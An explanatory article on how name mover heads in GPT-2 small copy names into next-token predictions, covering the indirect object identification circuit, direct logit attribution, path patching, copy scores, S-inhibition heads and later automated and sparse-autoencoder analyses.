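# Mover heads: how language models copy an earlier token to the next-token prediction

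## How does an attention head carry information to the next-word prediction?

A mover head is an attention head that copies a word from earlier in a text into a transformer language model's prediction of the next word. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and attention heads are the parts of them that carry information from one position in a text to another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary" as the next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They named the heads that do the final copying "name mover heads".

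### From tokens to logits

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Common first names are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, so the example has fourteen tokens, including the comma. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), and the model adds another vector that encodes the token's position.

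After the embedding step, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that work side by side, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that handles every position separately. Each head and MLP takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and all the outputs so far. Most of the measurements below depend on this property.

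The model predicts the next token from the last position, here the second "to". After the final layer, it normalises the vector at that position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

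Wang and colleagues use IO for the indirect object, "Mary", S1 and S2 for the first and second mentions of the subject, "John", and END for the last position. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The word "to" at END contains no information about Mary, whose name appears twelve positions earlier. MLPs work within a single position, so only attention heads can move that information to END.

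### What one head does

An attention head multiplies the residual stream $x_j$ at each position $j$ by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to produce three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The match between a query and a key determines how much of the value at the key's position the head passes on. The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to one. It then averages the values with those weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the size of the residual stream.

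Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices together in pairs, which shortens all this to two lines:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, and $h_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at $i$. The formulas leave out a constant scaling of the scores and the normalisation before each layer. Wang and colleagues place the transposes differently, but the meaning is the same. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes as a result.

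A head's attention weights can be studied separately from the information it moves. Elhage and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which one runs a model, stores every head's attention weights, and runs the model again with the attention weights fixed at those values. In the simplified models they studied, which have attention layers but no MLPs, the second run's logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

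One can also test for copying using the OV matrix alone. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives the change in the row token's logit when the head attends to the column token. If the diagonal entries are large and positive, attending to a token raises that same token's logit. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree. They based the count on the product's eigenvalues, and they warn that neither this statistic nor the alternatives they considered is conclusive for every possible matrix.

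Heads in late layers read from a residual stream that earlier heads have already changed. An earlier head can change a later head's value, which affects what information it moves, or its query or key, which affects where it attends. The token at END is only "to", so any information about Mary and John in a late head's query there must have come through earlier heads.

### Reading a head's effect off the logits

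Since the final residual stream is a sum, the logit of a token $t$ is a sum too, apart from the normalisation. Write $u_t$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to $t$, its unembedding vector, and $\sigma$ for the factor by which the final normalisation divides. The head's direct contribution is then

$$\frac{u_t \cdot h_{\text{END}}}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j A_{\text{END},j}\; u_t^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$$

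A head raises the logit of "Mary" to the extent that its output points along the unembedding vector of "Mary". Direct logit attribution measures this contribution, and the right-hand side splits it further by source token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same split by head and source position.

The scale $\sigma$ is difficult to handle because it depends on the size of the whole final vector, and therefore on every component at once. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) holds $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run, which makes each layer's effect on the logits exactly linear. Wang and colleagues skipped the correction and used the bare dot product. They acknowledge in a footnote that this gets the scale wrong, but the corrections they tried were complicated and left the plots and correlations much the same. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which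 studies how GPT-2 completes spans of years, tested this shortcut by intervention and got results that differed from those of the bare projection only in magnitude. This suggests that the relative sizes are more reliable than the absolute ones. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) adds that the projection is biased for heads in early layers, which is less of a concern for heads near the output.

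The projection also measures only the head's direct effect through the unembedding. If a later MLP uses what the head wrote, the resulting effect counts as the MLP's contribution.

### The task and its measure

Wang and colleagues named their test task indirect object identification, or IOI. In each sentence, an opening clause introduces two names, the main clause repeats one of them as the giver, and the model has to supply the other. They built the sentences from 15 templates, each in two versions that differ in the order of the opening names, and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Every filler is a single token, so positions line up across sentences.

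Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (the indirect object) minus that of the wrong name (the subject). Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The probability of the right name averaged only 49% because the model also gives probability to other words.

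The logit difference has advantages over the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The difference also cancels anything that favours both names equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next. However, it rises whether the right name's logit goes up or the wrong name's goes down, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

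In this example, which uses invented numbers, we already know how much one head at END would change each name's logit if it put all its attention on a given token.

| Source token | Attention from END | Push on "Mary" at full attention | Push on "John" at full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary (IO) | 0.60 | +4 | +1 |
| John (S1) | 0.10 | +1 | +4 |
| John (S2) | 0.05 | +1 | +4 |
| the other eleven tokens | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

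The head adds 0.60 × 4 + 0.15 × 1 = 2.55 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.60 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.20 to that of "John". Its direct contribution to the logit difference is 1.35, which by itself multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by nearly four. If the two mentions of John instead received 0.60 of the attention between them and Mary received 0.15, the last two columns would stay the same and the head would copy just as faithfully, but its contribution would be −1.35, so a copying head helps only if something directs its attention to the right name.

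### Taking a component out

Direct logit attribution only tallies each component's direct contribution to the output in a single run. To learn what a head does for the model, researchers replace the head's output and see how the answer changes. The simplest method, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant, and zero is an arbitrary value to put in its place. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other prompt.

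The information an average keeps depends on the texts it is taken over. An average over IOI sentences would keep the fact that one name occurs twice, which is true of all of them and is the clue that solves the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar, and so the expectation of a name, but no name repeats and no single answer is right. Wang and colleagues also took each average within one template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

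The invented head contributes 1.35 to the logit difference. Suppose the rest of the model contributes 2.00, for a total of 3.35. Zero ablation reduces the total to 2.00 and removes the head's whole push towards names. Suppose also that on three-name sentences the head spreads 0.75 of its attention over Alice, Bob and Charlie. Following the table, attention to one name raises the logits of other names by 1 per unit of attention, so replacing the head's output with its average over these sentences still adds 0.75 to both "Mary" and "John". The logit difference is again 2.00, but part of the general push towards names remains, and later components receive an input more like the ones they usually get.

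### Activation patching and path patching

Resampling is most informative when one chooses the other prompt carefully. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, explain the idea with two prompts about Matthew and Robert that differ in one word. The first ends "Robert gave a ring to" and the second ends "Matthew gave a ring to". In activation patching, one runs the model on the first prompt and stores a head's output, then runs the model on the second prompt with the stored output in place of the head's own. If the prediction shifts towards "Matthew", the right answer to the first prompt, the stored output carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

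Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer is fully restored. Patching an output from the intact prompt into a run on the altered one tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other direction tests whether the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. When either of two heads is enough by itself, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one repairs the answer.

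Changing a head's output also changes the residual stream that every later component receives, so activation patching mixes the head's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. It needs a sender (the head under test), a receiver (the logits, or the query, key or value input of some later head) and two prompts (an IOI sentence and its counterpart with three random names), and it takes four runs.

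1. Run the model on the three-name sentence and store all activations.
2. Run it on the IOI sentence and store all activations.
3. Run it on the IOI sentence again with the sender's output from run 1, and hold every other head at its value from run 2. The MLPs and normalisations recompute freely. Record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run it on the IOI sentence once more, with nothing altered except the receiver's input, which takes the value recorded in run 3. Everything after the receiver recomputes. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered model.

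Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every path from sender to receiver that passes through another head. When the receiver is the end of the residual stream, run 4 gives the sender's direct effect on the logits. This is slightly broader than direct logit attribution because it includes paths through MLPs. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 sentence pairs.

Suppose that, in the example of the invented head, 0.80 of the 2.00 from the rest of the model comes from a later head that responds to the invented head's output. Patching the invented head outright then lowers the logit difference by 1.35 + 0.80 = 2.15. Path patching to the logits measures the 1.35, and path patching to the later head's input measures the 0.80.

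In practice, researchers start at the logits, find the heads with the largest direct effect, make those heads' inputs the new receivers, and work backwards. Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the circuit they could find without this procedure. They patched each head's whole output on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Whether they scored by probability or by logit difference, they detected at most one of the three name mover heads. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

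Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, later extended the method to any set of paths. A network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ computes $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$, in which the input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Labelling each copy separately lets researchers feed the ordinary prompt to some paths and a different prompt to the others. They can then test a claim that only certain paths matter, because if it is true, the output should hardly change when the remaining paths receive the different prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues limit each result to the dataset used to measure it, since a part of a network may behave quite differently on other text.

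## What is a name mover head, and how was it found?

A name mover head is an attention head that attends from the last position of a text to an earlier name and raises that name's logit. Wang and colleagues found three of them in GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, by working backwards from the model's output with path patching.

### Working back from the logits

In the first round of path patching, Wang and colleagues patched each of the model's 144 heads at END in turn, with the logits as the receiver. If a head supplies information about which name is right, patching it should reduce the model's average logit difference of 3.56.

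Only a few heads, all in the final layers, had a large effect when patched. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it. The last two therefore normally push the model's prediction away from the right answer, and Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads.

Because the logit difference cancels anything that favours both names equally, this search can miss the heads that make the model predict a name at all. Ranking the right name above the wrong one is also easier than predicting it outright. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task as roughly 80%, with 79.7% in its own run. This is lower than the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues, probably because the right name has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name. The name mover heads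 explain how the model chooses between the two names, which is a narrower question than how it predicts the right one.

Wang and colleagues looked at where the three heads attend to learn what they do. From the END position, the heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object's name. An even spread over the fourteen tokens of the example sentence would give "Mary" about 0.07. Based on this, the researchers hypothesized that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to.

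The second part can be tested on the head's mistakes. If a head copies whatever it attends to, it should push up "John" when it attends to "John", even if "John" is the wrong answer. For 500 sentences, Wang and colleagues plotted a head's attention to each name against its direct contribution to that name's logit, adding together the attention to the two mentions of the subject. More attention to a name went with a larger push towards that name, for both the indirect object and the subject, with a correlation above 0.81. So the copying does not seem to depend on which name is the right answer.

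### The copy score

The correlation comes from ordinary runs, in which a head's output mixes information from every position it attends to. Wang and colleagues therefore tested what the OV matrix alone does to a name, leaving out the head's attention.

1. Run the model on a sentence and take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first layer's MLP.
2. Multiply that vector by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on the name.
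3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to get logits.
4. Check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

In symbols, with $x_n$ for the vector from step 1 at a name $n$ and LN for the final normalisation, a sample counts as a success if

$$n \in \text{top}_5\left(W_U\,\text{LN}(W_{OV}\,x_n)\right)$$

The copy score is the proportion of successes over 1,000 samples. All three name mover heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Picking five tokens at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 would succeed about once in 10,000 tries, so even the average head scores far above chance.

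The first MLP is a sensible place to take the vector. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs one at a time, the model still did the task well unless the first was missing, which suggests that later components need what this MLP adds to the bare embedding.

The copy score shows that the weights of these heads turn a name into a prediction of that name, across many names. It doesn't measure whether the head attends to names, because step 2 assumes full attention, so a head could score 100% and contribute nothing to the task. The score also depends only on the name's rank, not on how strongly the head promotes it. A head that weakly favours "Mary" over everything else passes, but a head that strongly promotes "Mary" fails if it promotes five similar names even more.

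The test also differs from a real run because it feeds head 9.6 a vector from the bottom of the network, whereas in a real run the head reads the residual stream after nine layers have added their outputs. The score would be high even if those layers had overwritten the name. The scatter plot covers this case because it uses what the heads actually wrote, so the two tests together give stronger evidence than either alone. Both tests cover only first names.

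The procedure also works for tokens other than names and for operations other than copying. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) turns it into a general "OV score" by changing the token that step 4 looks for. With a number as input and the next number as the target, the score measures how well a head counts upwards.

### The circuit behind the name movers

To find out what guides the name mover heads' attention, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with those heads' queries as the receiver. They found four heads, which they named S-inhibition heads because the heads' output reduces the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

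They then traced what feeds the S-inhibition heads and found two pairs of heads that act at the second "John". One pair, which they called duplicate token heads, attends to the first "John". The other pair attends to the token just after the first "John", which is the attention pattern of induction heads. Induction heads, known from earlier work, respond to a sequence A B … A by attending to B and predicting it again. Induction heads need information about which token came before B, and with another round of path patching they found two previous token heads that supply it.

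Wang and colleagues found three further heads by searching on the S-inhibition heads' keys. They labelled these heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are blurrier versions of the duplicate token and induction patterns. Finally, they knocked out the name mover heads to check for copies they had missed, and found eight backup name mover heads that contribute more to the answer when the main three are knocked out.

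Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, a subset of the model's components that they argue produces the behaviour. The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | record which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (fuzzy) | S2 | S1 | signal that the name has occurred before |
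| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9 (fuzzy) | S2 | token after S1 | the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | steer name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copy the name |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | varies | copy names when the main three are missing |
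| **Whole circuit** | 26 heads | | | 87% of the model's logit difference |

The total of 26 heads is not definitive. Wang and colleagues count 28, also in seven classes, in the abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared in 2023. The total also depends on the cut-off for backup heads. They kept the eight whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2% and that belonged to no other class. They called this choice arbitrary and found that the exact selection hardly changes how the circuit behaves.

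### What the 87% measures

Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. Their circuit is a set of pairs of a head and a token position, and it contains 1.1% of all such pairs. To measure faithfulness, they mean-ablated every pair outside the circuit, replacing the head's output at that position with an average over the three-name sentences. A name mover head therefore keeps its real output at END and gives an average output everywhere else.

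The full model's average logit difference, $F(M)$, was 3.56. The circuit's average, $F(C)$, differed from it by $|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$, or 13%. The circuit therefore keeps a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

The 87% figure is for the 26 heads together with all twelve MLPs, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place when they tested the circuit. The MLPs matter, since the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer. The measure also compares two averages, so if the circuit favours the right name too strongly in some sentences and too weakly in others, the errors cancel. A small gap therefore does not guarantee a close match on each sentence.

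Wang and colleagues also assembled a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads by leaving out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, which makes it just as faithful as the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone is no reason to prefer the larger one.

For that they needed another criterion, which they call completeness. Suppose a model has two separate sets of heads, either of which can do the whole task alone. A circuit containing only the first set would be perfectly faithful, but knocking out that set would disable the circuit, while the full model could still do the task with the second set. A complete circuit should stay close to the model when any of the circuit's heads are removed from both. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the naïve circuit did not.

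They then searched for the worst case by removing heads one at a time, choosing each to widen the gap. The gap reached 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference, and was about as large for the naïve circuit. The sets of heads that produced these gaps mixed several classes and usually had no clear interpretation. The circuit therefore describes the model well in its normal state and under some kinds of damage, but very poorly when certain combinations of heads are removed.

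Their last criterion, minimality, is that the circuit should contain no unnecessary heads. For each head, they found a set of other heads such that, after removing that set, removing this head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low, and some heads barely meet it.

### Finding the heads again

The manual search took several rounds of patching and a lot of judgement about which heads to pursue. Automatic methods require less judgement. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six of these methods on GPT-2 small and the IOI task in *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit from the company Lexsi Labs.

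Three of the six belong to a family called edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the result of patching every connection without performing each patch. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the basic version computes

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the sender's outputs on the original and the altered prompt, and the gradient measures how sensitive the logit difference $\mathcal{L}$ is to the receiver's input. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all connections at once. The price is a linear approximation, and the two variants, EAP-IG and EAP-GP, reduce the error by averaging gradients over several points between the two runs.

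Of the other three methods, ACDC deletes connections one by one and keeps those whose deletion changes the result. IBCircuit trains a mask over the components. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. Seth and colleagues compared each method's fifteen top-ranked components with fifteen heads from the published circuit. They also scored the circuits for faithfulness, both by patching between prompts and by setting everything outside the circuit to zero.

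| Method | Published heads recovered, out of 15 | Patching score | Zero-ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The EAP methods' choices concentrate on the name mover and S-inhibition heads, so they agree with the manual search on the heads that matter most here. This agreement is some evidence for the manual search's result, but the EAP methods approximate patching and use the same logit difference, so they share the original search's assumptions. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor performance to forcing its output into a fixed number of components.

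CD-T is unusual in scoring high on faithfulness while finding none of the published heads. Twelve of its fifteen places went to the model's twelve MLPs, which could not be on the published list because the original search considered only attention heads. The faithfulness scores call for some caution. At the setting Seth and colleagues used, a circuit keeps about 70% of the model's components, so a high score is much easier to reach than it was for the 26 heads. They also ran each method with only one random seed.

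In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 work out what the components of already identified circuits do. For IOI in GPT-2 small, these components were 18 heads. The agent ran its own experiments on each component, and across six tasks its descriptions often matched those of the human researchers. However, Haklay and colleagues found evidence that the model had memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues. A match with the literature is therefore weak evidence that the original labels are correct.

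The most independent check uses no prompts. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) use the product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens in the vocabulary. For each name in a list, they check whether the highest-scoring output token is the name itself. In their main setting for GPT-2 models, a head counts as a name copier if this is true for at least 15% of the names. Reversing the sign of the scores identifies heads that suppress names. The test resembles the copy score, but it starts from the bare embedding instead of the state after the first MLP, and the name must be the top token, not just one of the top five.

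The method identified all the name mover heads and negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small. It also found 25 other heads that do similar things, which earlier analyses had not reported. To check that such scores pick out heads that matter, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of up to 150 of the top-scoring name-copying heads in a larger model, Pythia 12B, to zero. Accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24%, while accuracy on control tasks went from 90% to 92%. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on the name-copying task at 100%.

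The 25 extra heads make the name movers look less special as copiers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may be active in other tasks. Their method leaves out the QK matrix, so it does not show when a head will attend to a name, or to which one. On IOI sentences, this difference in attention is probably much of what separates 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 from the other heads that can copy a name.

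## How does a name mover head pick the right name?

A name mover head picks the right name through its query at END, the last position of the prompt. In earlier layers, the four S-inhibition heads write information about the repeated name into the residual stream at END. This lowers the name movers' attention to that name, so they copy the other one.

### Why the choice sits in the query

Compare "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary" in one and "John" in the other. A position in GPT-2 can read only from itself and earlier positions, so in the opening clause the residual stream at "Mary" and at "John" is the same in both sentences, at every layer. The keys and values at those two positions are therefore the same too. In the ratio of a head's attention to the two names, the softmax's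 denominator cancels:

$$\frac{A_{\text{END},\text{Mary}}}{A_{\text{END},\text{John}}} = \exp\left(x_{\text{END}}^\top W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}})\right)$$

Of the terms on the right, only $x_{\text{END}}$ can differ between the sentences, so only the query can change which of these two positions gets more of the head's attention. The argument does not cover the second "John" (S2), where the key could also matter.

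Wang and colleagues gave a looser version of this reasoning. The name movers' value matrices appeared simply to copy, and the key at the indirect object's position probably held little information about the task because it comes so early in the sentence. They therefore traced only the inputs to the queries. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the inputs to the name movers' queries and keys separately on 100 IOI prompts, and the S-inhibition heads rank first for the queries but tenth for the keys.

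The formula also shows how an earlier head can steer a later one. If the earlier head adds a vector $h$ at END, the exponent changes by $h^\top W_{QK}(x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}})$. The invented head from the first section put 0.60 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.10 on the first "John". That is a ratio of 6, so the exponent is $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$. A vector that lowered the exponent by 3.6 would change the ratio to 1 to 6, and the head would mostly copy "John".

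### The S-inhibition heads

Path patching from head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 to the name movers' queries significantly lowered the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues patched all four heads together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" (S1) and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2. They do not attend directly to S1, yet they cause the name movers to avoid S1. Information about S1 must therefore already be at S2 when the S-inhibition heads read from it.

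Wang and colleagues traced that information by patching the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values in turn. The values mattered most, and no head had a significant effect through the queries. The duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 had the clearest effects through the values.

In the example, the induction heads find "went", the token after the first "John", in two steps. First, previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 copy information about "John" into the residual stream at "went". Then, in an induction head, the query from the second "John" matches the key at "went", because that key now contains information about "John".

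Wang and colleagues suggest that the three "fuzzy" heads, which act on the S-inhibition heads' keys, amplify the signal from the other heads. Oddly, heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect these keys, but in the opposite direction.

A test on random text supports these labels. Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. Of the model's 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that occurrence. Head 0.10 did not stand out in this test. In ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, unless that token is a name that has already occurred.

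The circuit depends heavily on each of these classes. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the 26-head circuit, then removed a whole class from the circuit and measured the logit difference that remained.

| Class removed from the circuit | Heads | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
| none | | about 3.10 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 |
| Induction, including fuzzy | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 |
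| Duplicate token, including fuzzy | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.24 |

Without the S-inhibition heads, the circuit scores the two names almost equally. The full model might lose less of the difference between them, since its other heads could compensate.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tracks when information moves through the circuit. After layer 6, information about the position of S1 is complete at S2, but no later component has moved it yet. After layer 8, it has reached END, along with the subject's name, just before the name movers in layers 9 and 10 use it.

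Some steps in this process remain untested. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the QK matrices of the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens, or whether their OV matrices copy positions. They also did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to mark position, when such heads usually predict the next token.

### Two signals: which name and which place

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. A token signal would carry the identity of the repeated name, so the name movers would avoid "John" wherever it appears. A position signal would carry the position of the name's first mention, so they would avoid that position whatever name is there. In ordinary IOI sentences, both signals always steer the name movers away from the same token.

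Wang and colleagues separated the token signal from the position signal by replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads at once with their outputs on altered sentences. They altered the sentences in three ways: swapping the two names in the opening clause, making the indirect object the giver, and replacing both names with random ones. Combinations of these changes give every pairing of a right, irrelevant or inverted token signal with a right or inverted position signal. They let the later layers recompute after each replacement, because the later name movers respond partly to the earlier ones.

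The results fit a simple sum well. Let $S_{\text{tok}}$ be 1 if the donor's repeated name is the original subject, 0 if it is a random name, and −1 if it is the indirect object. Let $S_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 if the donor's repeated name first occurs in the original subject's place and −1 if it occurs in the other place. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

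For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the six conditions look like this, with Alice and Bob as the random names:

| Donor sentence | $S_{\text{pos}}$ | $S_{\text{tok}}$ | Measured | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
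| John and Mary … John gave | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob gave | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the donor "John and Mary … Mary gave", the repeated name is "Mary", so the token signal steers the name movers away from the right answer. But the position signal is still right, because "Mary" comes second in the donor, as "John" does in the original. The fit gives 2.31 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = 1.32, and the measured value is 1.77.

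In the donor "John and Mary … John gave", the token signal is right and the position signal is wrong. The fit predicts 2.31 × (−1) + 0.99 × 1 = −1.32, and the measured value is −0.99. In both cases the two signals conflict, and the model follows the position signal.

With both signals inverted, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary", and the name movers attend to S1 and copy it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two signals fully account for the average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names. They report a mean error of 7% of the baseline for the fit, but every measured value lies above its fitted one, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula would cut the average error to about 0.10. That constant may reflect a small push towards the right name from elsewhere in the model.

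Wang and colleagues then tested whether the position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences where the position was changed lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. So these heads supply the position signal but little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may read the name directly from the second "John" (S2).

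### What the position signal encodes

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode mostly the distance between S1 and S2. When they patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from sentences that had longer openings but the same distance from S1 to S2, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This rules out a signal based on the name's absolute position. The result fits a distance signal, but it also fits any other signal that a longer opening doesn't change. They called the question of what the signal encodes one of the most interesting left open.

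Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector $\mathbf{z}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \varepsilon$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ collects the outputs of all twelve heads in a layer, just before the matrix $W_O$. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction called a feature, and $f_i \ge 0$ is its strength. On any given token, most features have strength zero. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $\mathbf{z}$ that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

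Kissane and colleagues rewrote the output of attention layer 5 in this way on IOI sentences and set one feature at a time to zero. Zeroing any one of three features notably lowered the logit difference. All three are active on repeated tokens, and their activation depends on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after the word "and". This suggested that the position signal encodes which side of "and" the repeated name first appeared on.

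They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2, where the induction heads work, with those from a heavily altered sentence. It had random names and filler text at the start and between S1 and S2, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model scored 93% on a scale where 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the result of zeroing these outputs. If the signal encoded the distance from S1 to S2, the added filler should have lowered the score far more.

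A second test replaced "and" with "alongside", and the model kept only 43%. A signal meaning "the repeated name was the second name in the sentence" should have survived this change, so Kissane and colleagues reject that alternative.

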